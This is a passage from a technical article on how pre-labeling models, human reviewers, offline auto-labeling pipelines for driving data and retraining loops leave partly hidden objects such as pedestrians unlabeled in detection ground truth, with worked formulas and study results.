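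The researchers changed only the share of blasts among the feedback images. When it was 20%, individual users missed roughly 35 to 40% of the blasts in the unlabeled images. When it was 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The mix of unlabeled images was the same in both cases, so people had evidently adjusted to how often the feedback images showed a blast. Each image showed a single cell, so the experiment tests how people decide whether a cell is a blast, not how they search for an object in a busy scene.

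Having more people vote doesn't always help. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalyzed, only 10% of the images showed blasts. Individual students missed 51% of them on average, and the majority of seven students missed even more. A majority improves on its members only if each is right more than half the time. If each reviewer finds an object with probability p, and they work independently, the majority of three finds it with probability

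p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.4 this is 35%, which is worse than one reviewer alone. A team can instead keep every object that at least one of the three reviewers adds, which raises the probability of finding an object to 1 − (1 − p)³, or 78%. This also lets in more false additions, which someone else has to check. Penquitt and colleagues used this method in their 2026 relabeling project.

Epping and colleagues also found a way to correct the decisions. They asked some users for a probability instead of a yes or no, and adjusted the answers with the formula

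ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β,

where p is the stated probability, f the adjusted one, and α and β are numbers fitted to the images with known answers. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a probability of 30% becomes 54%, which turns a "no" into a "yes". The researchers applied the formula first to each person's answers and then to the average of nine people. In the condition with 20% blasts in the feedback, the final labels missed about 9% of the blasts, with false alarms near 3%. Simple yes-or-no votes by nine people missed 28%. This can rescue a doubtful figure that several people have looked at, but it can't recover one that nobody has marked.

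### Showing reviewers more candidates

Lowering the score threshold turns some omissions into boxes that the reviewer only has to judge. The woman behind the van scored 0.15, so at a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.3 she would have a box. *Faster Bounding Box Annotation for Object Detection in Indoor Scenes* (2018) gives formulas for the resulting work:

- boxes to add = real objects × (1 − recall);
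- boxes to remove = detections × (1 − precision).

The paper notes that removing a box is very fast, while drawing one takes longer. But there can be many more boxes to remove than to draw. Suppose the lower threshold adds boxes for 70 of the 100 missed pedestrians, along with 3,000 false boxes. At two seconds per deletion, removing the false boxes takes 100 minutes, or about 86 seconds for each extra pedestrian. If reviewers overlook 1% of the false boxes, 30 of them stay in the ground truth. The 30 pedestrians who still have no box are probably the hardest to see, so r is likely to be lower for them.

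According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Taib and colleagues recommend thresholds that minimize missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. They also warn against adding more marks, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. Both recommendations are hard to follow with the same model, because a lower threshold produces more marks.

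People also don't reliably dismiss false marks. The readers called back most of the healthy women whose cases the AI wrongly flagged (39% specificity), though they had called back even more of them without AI. In Kunar's experiments, false cues increased false alarms. A lower threshold therefore works better for objects whose false boxes are easy to recognize, such as large, clear pedestrians, than for dim shapes in a doorway.

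A second model can propose objects for which the first produced no candidate at any threshold. Let c be the share of the first model's misses that the second also misses. The share left out of the ground truth is then

q = m × c × (1 − r).

If the second model also misses 10% of hidden pedestrians, and its misses are independent of the first model's, c is 0.1 and only ten people remain for reviewers to find. If both models tend to miss the same people, c might be 0.6. Sixty people then remain, and with r still at 0.6, q is 2.4%. The benefit therefore depends more on how different the second model's mistakes are than on how good it is overall. A model that uses different training data or a different sensor is a better choice than a second version of the first.

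The team has to run and maintain both models, and reviewers have to delete both models' false boxes. Someone also has to merge boxes that mark the same object. Penquitt and colleagues needed experts to do this even when people had drawn the boxes. The experiments above didn't test a second model with human reviewers, and a fuller draft could make reviewers search less for objects that both models missed.

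### Searching before the proposals appear

Reviewers can also search the image before they see any boxes. Kunar tested this order with 20 students, who each looked at 1,000 mammograms per condition, a tenth of them with a cancer. In one condition, the software's cues appeared with the image. In the other, students answered without cues, then saw them and answered again. Searching first reduced misses from 29% to 21% without significantly increasing false alarms.

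The gain came from cancers for which the software had marked the wrong place. For cancers in images with no cue, the difference wasn't significant, but each student saw only 20 of these per condition, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Neither case quite matches the woman behind the van, whose image has eleven boxes, all around real people.

When the cue was correct, however, searching first led students to miss 11% of the cancers, compared with 6% when they saw the cue from the start. Kunar suggests that they sometimes stuck to their first answer. Kunar also cites a concern that people will do the first search carelessly if they expect the software to catch what they miss. In an earlier eye-tracking study, people looked at less of the image when they knew that cues would follow.

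The order of work should be fixed. In another experiment, Kunar let students decide, after their first answer, whether to see the cues. They chose to see them in only 34% of cases and missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the cues appeared automatically.

For street images, annotators could first mark each pedestrian with a point instead of a full box. Software could then match the points to the proposals and send every point without a box to a reviewer. This takes less work than drawing all boxes by hand, but someone still has to search every image, which uses up some of the time that pre-labels save. One pass may also not be enough. In the 2026 project by Penquitt and colleagues, experts found that 4 to 12% of the visible objects, depending on the dataset, were still missing after three rounds of searching. Searching for a single class seems to work better. In their earlier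 relabeling of KITTI pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues checked 200 finished images and found only two more people, against 379 in total.

### Measuring recovery with planted omissions

A team can estimate r by deleting correct boxes from some drafts and measuring the share that reviewers restore. If reviewers restore 60 of 100, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. With only 20 deletions of one kind, such as pedestrians at night, it is about 21 points. The team must pay for reliable labels on the test images and for review time that produces no new labels. It must also put every deleted box back afterwards, or the test itself will create omissions.

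Deleted boxes belong to objects that the labeling model found, and these are probably easier for people to find as well. If so, the estimate of r is too high. *Check Your Blind Spots* counts deleted objects separately from those the detector missed. A labeling team can collect real misses by having people label a sample without seeing the model's boxes, then picking out the objects the model didn't propose. This takes more labeling per missed object, because the model will also have found most of the objects these annotators label.

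Planted omissions can also train reviewers if they learn afterwards what they missed. The results of Epping and colleagues suggest that frequent omissions in the feedback could keep people searching but also lead to more false additions. They recommend separate sets for training and measuring. For omissions, this means a training set with as many as the team finds useful and a measuring set in which they are as rare as in real work. If omissions are much more common in the measuring set than in ordinary drafts, reviewers may search harder than usual, and the measured r will again be too high.

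## Labeling driving data offline

A moving car has to detect a pedestrian behind a van using only what its sensors have recorded so far. Offline labeling software works on a recording, so it can also use later frames in which the pedestrian has stepped into full view. It finds an object where it is easy to detect, follows it through the recording, and uses the clear frames to label the difficult ones. This can recover some hidden pedestrians without a human reviewer. But teams often use the software to label far more data than people could check box by box, so its remaining errors enter the ground truth without review.

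### From detections to tracks

*Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes 3D Auto Labeling, a pipeline from the driverless taxi company Waymo that many later systems build on. From about 20 seconds of lidar data, or 200 frames, it produces a 3D box for each vehicle and pedestrian it detects in each frame. The researchers trained its neural networks on labels from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of 1,150 such recordings. The pipeline has six steps.

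1. A detector searches each frame for objects. It receives the lidar points from the current frame and the four before it, shifted to cancel out the recording car's own movement. It runs at ten different rotations of the scene, and software merges the results.
2. A tracker discards detections with a score below 0.1 and links the others across frames. It predicts where each object should be next and matches that prediction to the new boxes.
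3. For each track, software cuts out the lidar points inside and just around the object's boxes in every frame.
4. A simple classifier decides whether a vehicle stood still for the whole recording, based on how much its box moved. It was right more than 99% of the time. All pedestrians count as moving, because even people who stand still move their arms and heads.
5. A refinement network corrects the boxes. For a parked car, it merges the points from all frames and predicts a single box. For a moving object, it predicts a new box in each frame, using the points from two frames on either side and the object's path for up to five seconds before and after.
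6. Software places the refined boxes back into the individual frames as labels. Tracks with fewer than seven usable detections skip steps 4 and 5, so their boxes become labels without refinement.

One 20-second recording took about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, nearly all of it for detection. That is far too slow for a moving car but acceptable for labeling, especially since many processors can share the work.

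### What past and future frames add

Lidar measures only the surfaces that face it. As the recording car drives past a parked van, it scans the back, then the side, then the front, and the merged points show most of the van's outline. Qi and colleagues tested how much of the benefit depends on future frames. The table shows the share of vehicle boxes whose IoU with the reference label exceeded a threshold.

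| Frames used for refinement | Parked, IoU over 0.7 | Parked, over 0.8 | Moving, over 0.7 | Moving, over 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past and current | 77.6% | 49.2% | 84.3% | 62.7% |
| Past, current and future | 82.3% | 56.9% | 85.7% | 65.8% |

For parked vehicles, using only past frames was no better than using only the current frame, which gave 78.1% and 50.3%. Qi and colleagues explain that refinement works best when it starts from the clearest view of the object, which often comes later in the recording.

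These figures measure only how well boxes fit. Average precision (AP), which summarizes precision and recall over all confidence thresholds on a scale from 0 to 100, also reflects how many objects the pipeline finds. For vehicles, tracking and refinement raised AP from 79.7 to 84.5 at an IoU threshold of 0.7, and from 49.4 to 57.8 at 0.8. For pedestrians at the usual threshold of 0.5, AP rose only from 81.8 to 82.9.

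The gain for pedestrians is small because the detector in step 1 uses no future frames. Future frames mainly help to fit a box to an object that the detector has already found. When Qi and colleagues replaced the tracker with one that used the reference labels to link boxes correctly, pedestrian AP rose by just 0.14 points. They concluded that detecting pedestrians had more room for improvement than linking their boxes.

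### DetZero and later systems

*DetZero* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) kept the general design but changed the tracking and refinement. A tracker built for live driving tends to break a track when an object disappears briefly. DetZero's tracker keeps every track open until the recording ends, so an object that reappears can rejoin its old track. It first matches high-scoring detections to the tracks, then uses low-scoring ones to continue tracks still unmatched.

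The tracker then runs again from the last frame to the first, and software merges the two sets of tracks. For the woman behind the van, the backward pass can start where she is in plain view and follow her into the earlier frames, where only her head and shoulder are visible. Later frames therefore help to find objects as well as to fit boxes.

DetZero also drops the distinction between parked and moving objects. One network estimates a single size for the whole track, another corrects the position in each frame, and a third rescores the boxes so that false detections rank lower. On the dataset's validation recordings, DetZero reached an AP of 89.5 for both vehicles and pedestrians, compared with 84.5 for vehicles and 82.9 for pedestrians with 3D Auto Labeling.

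Ma and colleagues used a stricter measure, counting a real object as fully tracked only if a single predicted track matched at least 80% of its boxes. With the older type of tracker and no refinement, 24% of vehicles and 27% of pedestrians were fully tracked. DetZero's tracker and refinement raised these figures to 58% and 52%. Some of the remaining objects had badly fitting boxes rather than no boxes, but nearly half of the pedestrians still lacked a complete and accurate track.

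Ma and colleagues also trained one detector on auto-labels for 90% of the training recordings and another on human labels for all of them. The auto-labels contained fewer pedestrians and missed some distant ones. But the detector trained on them scored 78.6 for pedestrians, against 77.5 for the one trained on human labels. For vehicles, it scored 74.1 against 75.4. The researchers attribute the higher pedestrian score to a detector producing fewer false positives when it is trained without these hard examples. A detector's good score is therefore weak evidence that its training labels were complete.

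The basic method was still in use in 2026. *A Differentiable Optimization Framework for Registering Sequential Bounding Boxes* (2026) describes modern auto-labeling as a sequence of detecting, tracking and refining. It lists newer systems, including Fusion4DAL, which combines lidar with camera images, and OpenBox, which uses general-purpose vision models to label objects without task-specific training. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) adds images taken from above, in which parked vans hide less of the street. Detectors trained on its labels were competitive with those trained on ground truth, but only at moderate IoU thresholds.

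### What "on par with humans" covers

The abstract of the Waymo paper describes the auto-labels as "on par with human labels". The evidence comes from five recordings, chosen at random from the 202 in the validation set. Twelve experienced labelers shared the relabeling, with three working independently on each recording. They produced about 2,300 labels, counting one per object track. Qi and colleagues scored these labels and the auto-labels against the dataset's published labels. Ma and colleagues later scored DetZero on the same five recordings. The table gives AP for vehicles.

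| IoU measured | Threshold | People | 3D Auto Labeling | DetZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 3D | 0.7 | 86.45 | 85.37 | 90.24 |
| In 3D | 0.8 | 60.49 | 56.93 | 67.61 |
| From above, ignoring height | 0.7 | 93.86 | 92.80 | 95.15 |
| From above, ignoring height | 0.8 | 86.27 | 87.55 | 90.04 |

People scored low at 0.8 in 3D because it is difficult to draw a precise box around an incomplete set of points. Where their boxes matched a published label, the average IoU was only 81%. The auto-labels reached 80%, so they fit vehicles about as well as the human boxes did.

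However, the study covered only 100 seconds of driving and no pedestrians. According to Ma and colleagues, the difficulty level used for these scores includes only objects with more than five lidar points, which leaves out some of the hardest cases. The scoring method may also have put people at a disadvantage. AP depends on ranking boxes by confidence, which people don't provide, so Qi and colleagues ranked human boxes by the number of lidar points inside them. A badly drawn box around a nearby vehicle would therefore rank high.

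The auto-labels in the study also seem to have missed more objects than the human labels did. They matched 24,146 of the published boxes, while the human labels matched 25,641, apparently an average over the three sets. Beyond 50 meters, the auto-labels matched 5,338 boxes and the human labels 6,135, so the auto-labels matched 13% fewer. Poor fit explains little of this difference, because an overlap of only 3% was enough to count as a match.

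Qi and colleagues state that the three people worked independently of one another, but not whether their labels or the published ones started from empty scenes or from a model's draft. If both sets started from drafts by similar models, they could share omissions, and the comparison wouldn't count those as errors.

The pipeline may also have had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same dataset. It could learn that dataset's labeling conventions, such as how far a box extends behind the visible points, while the people relabeling the data had only the labeling instructions and their own experience.

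Accounts of the relabeling also differ. Ma and colleagues write that people relabeled from single frames, whereas the published labels were based on several. That would have given the relabelers less information than the pipeline had. But Qi and colleagues write that the labelers followed the dataset's own protocol, and count one label per track, which suggests that people saw whole sequences. The study supports the narrow claim that, for vehicles with enough lidar points, auto-labels fit the published boxes about as well as a second person's labels do.

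### Errors that later steps can and cannot repair

Because each step builds on the one before, the stage at which an error enters determines whether the pipeline can still repair it.

| Error | Can a later step repair it? |
|---|---|
| The detector misses an object in a few frames | Often, if the tracker bridges the gap or runs in both directions |
| The detector misses an object in every frame | No, because there is no track to refine |
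| The detector finds an object that isn't there | Sometimes, if rescoring lowers its confidence |
| The tracker splits one object into several tracks | Partly, if a backward pass rejoins them |
| The tracker joins two objects into one track | Rarely, because refinement treats them as one object |
| A car that moved is classified as parked | No in 3D Auto Labeling, which gives it a single box; DetZero has no such step |
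| A box has the wrong size or position | Often, if other frames show the object clearly |

3D Auto Labeling missed some pedestrians who were sitting. More frames help little in such cases, because a seated person may hold the same pose for the whole recording. The pipeline also missed heavily hidden objects and wrongly labeled some car-shaped objects as cars. Qi and colleagues suggest that camera images could help with these errors.

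Offline labeling may therefore leave a different group of people unlabeled than human review does. In the running example, the labeling model misses 100 partly hidden pedestrians. Suppose 70 of them later step into plain view, and the backward pass recovers 60 of those. The ground truth still lacks 40 people, the same number as after human review. But 30 of the 40 stay partly hidden throughout, and a dataset labeled this way would contain few examples of such pedestrians.

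Tracking also multiplies errors. If the detector mistakes a signpost for a pedestrian and the tracker follows it for 20 seconds, the dataset gains 200 false labels from one mistake. If refinement makes a parked truck's box too short, it is too short in every frame. A team that counts wrong tracks as well as wrong boxes can tell whether 200 false labels came from one mistake or many.

Other errors come from the sensor. *AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026) reports that in widely used lidar datasets, objects more than about 150 meters away return fewer than ten points each. With so few points, a pedestrian and a post can look much alike. A pipeline that uses only lidar can't add what the lidar failed to record, and a camera model trained on the pipeline's boxes learns the same omissions.

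If an object disappears temporarily, software can estimate where it was. *BeyondSight* (2026) generated labels for hidden objects in nuScenes, another driving dataset. The average position error was 0.14 meters for the first two seconds out of sight, 0.52 meters for the next two, and 1.11 meters between four and six seconds. The average error was 0.24 meters where the software could interpolate and 0.56 meters where it had to extrapolate. Later frames therefore help locate even a completely hidden object, provided that it reappears.

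Refinement can also damage correct data. Software that fits a smooth path can't always distinguish a sudden movement from measurement noise. If a car brakes at 8 m/s² for half a second, a simple one-second moving average reduces the peak to 4 m/s². Refinement networks are more complex, but they also combine information from many frames and could understate hard braking or a pedestrian's sudden step into the road.

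### The Waymo Open Motion Dataset

*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public dataset for training and testing models that predict where road users will go next. It contains about 104,000 recordings of 20 seconds each, a total of 574 hours from six US cities, with 7.64 million object tracks. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues considered hand labeling at this scale too expensive, so they used the pipeline by Qi and colleagues.

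Most earlier datasets of this kind used the output of the car's live perception system as ground truth, including its noise and broken tracks. Ettinger and colleagues compared the position errors of three sets of vehicle boxes and found that the offline labels were about as accurate as human ones and much more accurate than those from a live detector. But they used the same five relabeled recordings as the earlier study, so the comparison wasn't a second independent test. It also covered only vehicles, and none of the recordings came from the new dataset.

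Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared the dataset with outside measurements. In January 2023 they filmed driverless taxis and the surrounding traffic in Phoenix from a helicopter. They checked the resulting tracks against 60 hand-measured distances and found a typical error of about one meter along the road.

One test concerned headways, the times between successive cars as a queue starts moving at a green light. Zhang and colleagues also used an older study for data on human drivers, in which Lin and Thomas had measured headways from traffic cameras at three US intersections.

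| Position in the queue | Traffic cameras (2005) | Waymo dataset | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 2.31 s | 2.89 s | +25% |
| 3rd | 2.11 s | 2.49 s | +18% |
| 4th | 1.99 s | 2.15 s | +8% |
| 5th | 1.89 s | 2.17 s | +15% |
| 6th | 1.86 s | 2.21 s | +19% |

Smoothing could produce longer headways by blurring the moment at which a car starts. But the two sets of measurements come from different streets and were made many years apart. In the more direct comparison, the 110 headways between human drivers in Phoenix didn't differ significantly from the 1,788 in the Waymo dataset. However, the driverless taxis' seven headways behind human drivers were all close to two seconds, shorter than any of the 169 such headways in the dataset.

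Zhang and colleagues also compared 38 instances of driverless taxis in Phoenix braking to a stop behind another car with 775 from the Waymo dataset. After correcting for measurement error in the helicopter data, they found that the Phoenix cases differed more from the Waymo cases in spacing and speed than the Waymo cases did from one another (p < 0.0001). Thirteen lane changes showed a similar pattern (p = 0.0086). The p-values are probably too small, because the test treated every pair of cases as independent, but each Phoenix case appears in hundreds of pairs. Even so, five of the 38 braking cases fit the dataset's usual patterns very poorly.

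The researchers conclude that the dataset underrepresents short headways and sharp braking. They suspect that smoothing contributes to this but can't separate its effect from other causes. The Waymo recordings date from before 2021, cover several cities and reflect older driving software.

The braking and lane-change tests give another reason to doubt that smoothing explains most of the difference. In both, the maneuvering car was the driverless taxi itself. A lidar doesn't detect the car it is mounted on, so the taxi's path presumably comes from its own positioning system, and the labeling pipeline would have affected only the cars around it. A better test would film the same traffic from above while the taxi records it. Zhang and colleagues call for such overlapping data. Until it exists, anyone who uses the dataset to study emergency braking should check the results against another source.

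### Labels from vision-language models

The Waymo pipeline needs thousands of human-labeled objects before it can label anything. Vision-language models, trained on images paired with text, can start from a list of class names. Griffin and colleagues tested three on everyday photographs and on the driving images of BDD. They summarized label quality with the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

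which is high only if both precision and recall are high. The table gives their cost estimates for each dataset and the best F1 any of the models reached.

| Dataset | Boxes drawn by people | Cost by hand | Cost of auto-labels | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (20 classes) | 40,058 | $1,442 | $0.05 | 0.785 |
| COCO (80 classes) | 849,945 | $30,598 | $0.42 | 0.640 |
| LVIS (1,203 classes) | 1,270,141 | $45,725 | $0.42 | 0.215 |
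| BDD (10 classes) | 1,286,871 | $46,327 | $0.29 | 0.499 |

A model would score about 0.5 if half of its boxes were right and it found half of the objects. The models' best labels for BDD are therefore far from usable as a test set. The models probably do worse on BDD than on Pascal VOC, even though BDD has fewer classes, because they had limited training on views from a car. The costs don't include human checking.

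The people who drew the reference boxes also made mistakes. In some images the models found objects that people had missed, and in one daytime street scene the researchers judged a model's labels better than the human ones. In a night scene, the models left several partly hidden cars and a bus unlabeled.

Griffin and colleagues warn against strict thresholds because they leave so many objects unlabeled. The best threshold for training was often lower than the one with the best F1. On Pascal VOC, YOLO-World's labels had the highest F1 at a threshold of 0.5, but detectors performed best when trained on its labels at 0.1 to 0.2. Recall was the best single predictor of a trained detector's performance, so in these experiments extra wrong boxes did less harm than missed objects.

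Some models produced no labels for BDD's separate "rider" and "motor" classes, however visible the objects were. Detectors trained on YOLO-World's labels scored 0 on both classes at all three thresholds tested, while one trained on human labels scored 0.31 and 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers attribute this to ambiguous class names and suggest more descriptive ones. A team can find this kind of gap by counting the labels in each class, which is much easier than noticing that one hidden pedestrian is unlabeled.

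Most of the researchers work for Voxel51, which has a commercial interest in showing that auto-labeling works. They call auto-labeling the best starting point for most object detection projects. Their results support this more strongly for everyday photographs than for driving, where they advise developers to weigh the savings against the loss in performance.

### What people still label and check

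Accounts from 2026 describe several ways to divide labeling between people and models. *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large perception model that Waymo trained on 50 million examples, each from ten seconds of driving. People had labeled a subset of the company's data. The team trained an offline labeling model on that subset, gave it lidar, camera and other sensor data from past and future frames, and used it to label the rest.

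The new model first trained on auto-labels with a confidence of at least 0.3. This threshold would have excluded a box with a score of 0.15, like the one for the woman behind the van. The model then trained on 600,000 recordings labeled by people, about one for every 83 examples in the first stage, and finally on 798 recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset. Training therefore ended with human labels, but the labeling model had also learned from them, so an omission common in them could enter through both the auto-labels and the human labels.

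More data kept improving the model, but by less and less. Li and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains partly to the quality of the auto-labels and partly to how repetitive driving data is. They describe a research model, so their figures don't show how Waymo labels data for the software in its taxis.

The lidar maker Aeva reversed the usual order for its AevaScenes dataset: people labeled 57,500 frames from scratch, with boxes up to 400 meters away, before a detector processed them. Narasimhan and colleagues chose this order because they found offline perception too unreliable beyond 200 meters, where objects are often hidden and can be tracked only briefly. Disagreements between the detector and the human labels were flagged for correction, and a frame-by-frame check followed. Annotators didn't see the model's output during their first search, but its detections could still reveal objects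 they had missed. An object that both missed would produce no disagreement, so only the final check could catch it.

*TruckDrive* (2026), a highway dataset, also begins with human labels. People selected more than 2,000 scenes and drew the boxes, then software tracked the objects and smoothed the boxes over time. Because people drew the boxes first, a model's draft couldn't anchor them, but smoothing can still change correct labels. A team can check for this by keeping the original boxes and reviewing the tracks that changed most.

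*DriveFoundry* (2026) uses rules and models to label the parts of a scene that they can handle reliably. For complex or ambiguous relations between objects, a vision-language model drafts labels and people review them. This concentrates human effort on the cases that the system flags as difficult. But the system may classify a street as routine when it has missed a pedestrian, so a team that works this way also needs people to search a random sample of the unreviewed scenes.

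## Retraining on labels the model helped to write

Once people have corrected a batch of pre-labels, a team can train the labeling model on it, use the new version to pre-label the next batch, and repeat the cycle. Each new version is trained on more data from the streets it has to label, so reviewers should have less to correct, but it is also trained on every error they left in earlier batches.

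*IAdet* (Marchesoni-Acland and Facciolo, 2023) describes a labeling tool that runs this loop continuously. While a person draws boxes, a detector trains in the background on the images finished so far and proposes boxes for the next one. In simulations on Pascal VOC, the tool cut labeling time by 25% on average, although its proposals only became useful after more than 100 images. For the three classes tested, the detector trained during labeling was about 96% as accurate as one trained afterward. However, the simulated annotator was a program that copied every box from the existing ground truth. It never overlooked an object, so the simulations couldn't show what happens when omissions remain in the labels.

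### A formula for the loop

Let m again be the share of objects that the labeling model misses and r the share of those that reviewers add, so that m(1 − r) of all objects stay unlabeled. In a simplified loop, the next model's miss rate is

next m = a + b × m(1 − r),

where a is the miss rate of a model trained on perfect labels, and b measures how strongly omissions teach a model to omit. If b is 0, unlabeled objects do no harm. If b is 1, leaving 4% of the objects unlabeled adds four percentage points to the next model's miss rate.

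The table applies the formula to a series of batches, each with 1,000 partly hidden pedestrians. It uses the invented values a = 0.05 and b = 1, and the first model misses 10% of the pedestrians.

| Batch | Miss rate if r = 0.6 | Left unlabeled | Miss rate if r = 0.2 | Left unlabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 40 | 10.0% | 80 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 36 | 13.0% | 104 |
| 3 | 8.6% | 34 | 15.4% | 123 |
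| 4 | 8.4% | 34 | 17.3% | 139 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 33 | 23.0% | 184 |
| Long run | 8.3% | 33 | 25.0% | 200 |

The same first model improves slightly in one case and gets much worse in the other, even though people review every batch in both. To find where the miss rate settles, set the next m equal to the current one. Then m = a + b × m(1 − r), so m × (1 − b(1 − r)) = a, and

m = a / (1 − b(1 − r)).

This gives 0.05 / 0.6 = 8.3% for r = 0.6 and 0.05 / 0.2 = 25% for r = 0.2. The result doesn't depend on the starting value of m, so a better first model only delays the rise. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the final value by b(1 − r), which is 0.4 for r = 0.6 and 0.8 for r = 0.2. With the perfect annotator in the IAdet simulation, r is 1 and the miss rate drops to a after one round. With no review and b = 1, the miss rate rises by five points per round until the formula gives impossible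 values above 100%.

The value of b matters as much as the quality of the review. If b is 0.3, the miss rate settles at 5.7% for r = 0.6 and at 6.6% for r = 0.2, so poor review does little damage.

The formula holds both a and r constant, although more training data should lower a, and r may fall as omissions become rarer. It also assumes that each model trains only on the latest batch, whereas a team that keeps its older batches would see slower changes. It ignores false boxes, and it uses a single b for all omissions, although their effect depends heavily on whether they follow a pattern.

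### Random and repeated omissions

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 pedestrians with only head and shoulders visible, and 200 of them, chosen at random, have no label. A detector whose scores match the frequencies in its training data will score each such pedestrian about 0.8, because 80% of them are labeled. With a threshold of 0.3, it will also detect people like the 200. In this case b is close to 0, and more data helps because chance differences between similar examples even out.

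Now suppose the 200 are all the people in dark coats, whom the labeling model misses every time. The training data then labels all of them as background. The next detector learns to score such people near 0, and b is close to 1. Adding more data labeled by the same model only pushes those scores closer to 0.

Reviewers can break up such a pattern without finding everyone. If they add boxes for a random 60% of the people in dark coats, the next detector should score the group at about 0.6 and detect nearly all of them. If they add only 20%, the score will be about 0.2, which is below the threshold, and the detector will miss nearly all of them. The real effect of r can therefore change abruptly where the formula changes smoothly. The effect also depends on which objects reviewers recover. If they add almost none of the people with just head and shoulders visible, every later model could miss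 that group.

Experiments with deleted labels suggest that b is often small when omissions are random. In *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018), researchers deleted 30% of the boxes in Pascal VOC before training a detector. They reasoned that its average precision on the training images would fall to about 70% if it learned to treat the unlabeled objects as background, but the precision was 84%. Although the detector's scores changed, unlabeled objects still scored much higher than empty regions. *SparseDet* (2022) tested the stage of a detector that picks out regions likely to contain an object. That stage found 83% of objects after training on all labels and 79% after training with 70% of the labels removed. By the formula, its b would be about 0.04 / 0.70, or 0.06.

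Other detectors are more sensitive. In *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (2020), the RetinaNet detector's accuracy dropped significantly as researchers removed more boxes at random. A labeling model's omissions are rarely random, so b is probably higher for them than any of these experiments suggests.

### When bias stays bounded

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, asked how far a bias can grow when a model's outputs keep flowing back into its training data. In their setup, each round adds h examples labeled by people and k labeled by the current model, and a new model then trains on everything collected so far. Let δ be the most by which training can shift a bias, such as the share of images labeled "dog", between the training data and the model's own output. They proved that the total shift from the original human labels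 never exceeds

δ × (h + k) / h,

however many rounds follow. If people label half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ. If they label a fifth, it is 5δ. The proof assumes that the kinds of images stay the same and that δ doesn't grow as the dataset does.

The limit, δ divided by the human share of new labels, has the same form as the fixed point above. With b = 1, the miss rate there settles at a / r, the error added per round divided by the share of omissions that people correct. But Taori and Hashimoto's human labels come from people working independently of the model. A pre-label that a reviewer has accepted isn't fully independent, because it may have anchored the reviewer.

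One experiment used a set of tiny images, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds with 80% model labels, the share of images that the model classified as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. With 50% model labels, it had risen by 0.3 points. Overall accuracy also rose, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the models had more data.

A second experiment used imSitu, a set of photographs of people doing things such as cooking. In activities where most of the people were labeled as women, the share of women was about 70%, but the first model predicted women 90% of the time. With δ at 20 points and 80% model labels, the limit is 100 points, so any result would fall within it. After 16 rounds, the model predicted women 97% of the time with 80% model labels and 95% of the time with 50%. In a text-generation experiment, one measure of repetition grew beyond the limit. The researchers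 had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can make the estimate too low.

How a model turns probabilities into labels affects δ. Suppose two thirds of the people in a set of indistinguishable photographs are nurses and one third are doctors. A model that always picks the likelier label labels all of them nurses, while one that draws labels at random in proportion to their probability preserves the original shares. A detection threshold can erase the less likely class in the same way. If a quarter of the dim shapes in doorways are pedestrians and each shape scores 0.25, a threshold of 0.3 leaves every pedestrian unlabeled. Drawing labels at random would keep the number of pedestrians about right but put most of the boxes around the wrong shapes, so it isn't suitable for ground truth.

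### Models trained on their own labels

A pseudo-label is a label that a model produces for its own further training or for another model's. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines confirmation bias as overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels. The model trains on its own mistake, becomes more confident in it, and is then harder to correct.

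Arazo and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, with 4,000 human labels and pseudo-labels for the rest. Plain pseudo-labeling led to an error rate of 11.4%, which mixup reduced to 7.2%. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, for example 70% cat and 30% truck, which discourages the model from becoming too confident. With only 500 human labels, the error rate was 32% even with mixup. Each training step used 100 images, of which on average only about one had a human label. Arazo and colleagues therefore included a minimum number of human-labeled images in each step, so that correct labels kept counteracting the model's mistakes. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also reports that confirmation bias is worse with fewer human labels, and suggests that most of it may set in early in training.

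Kim and Moghimi (2026), in *Multimodal Urban Tree Detection from Satellite and Street-Level Imagery*, trained a detector to find trees in street-level photographs, then compared three ways of adding new labels over ten rounds. The first added the detector's own detections scoring above 0.8, without review. In the second, people checked images containing at least one detection scoring below 0.5. The third combined both. The test images contained 3,791 labeled trees.

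| Labels added in each round | Missed trees | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 955 | 469 |
| The detector's own, unchecked | 1,253 | 369 |
| Checked by people | 496 | 316 |
| Both | 464 | 303 |

Without review, recall fell from 0.75 to 0.67 while precision hardly changed. Most of the added images had just one label, on the most obvious tree, so every other tree in them counted as background. The detector's confidence dropped, and fewer of its detections passed the threshold. By the last round it was adding about 100 images, down from nearly 1,000. Some errors also persisted, with the same objects that weren't trees detected confidently in round after round.

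The experiment doesn't show that unchecked labels always do this. A threshold lower than 0.8 might have done less harm, and the groups received different amounts of new data. But the hybrid group used the same kind of confident detections and still had the fewest misses, so pseudo-labels seem to do far less damage when people keep adding labels for the harder objects.

The detector trained on human-checked labels also found some trees that annotators had missed. In the last round, about 85% of its confident "false positives" were real trees missing from the labels. This would be expected if people overlook trees partly at random.

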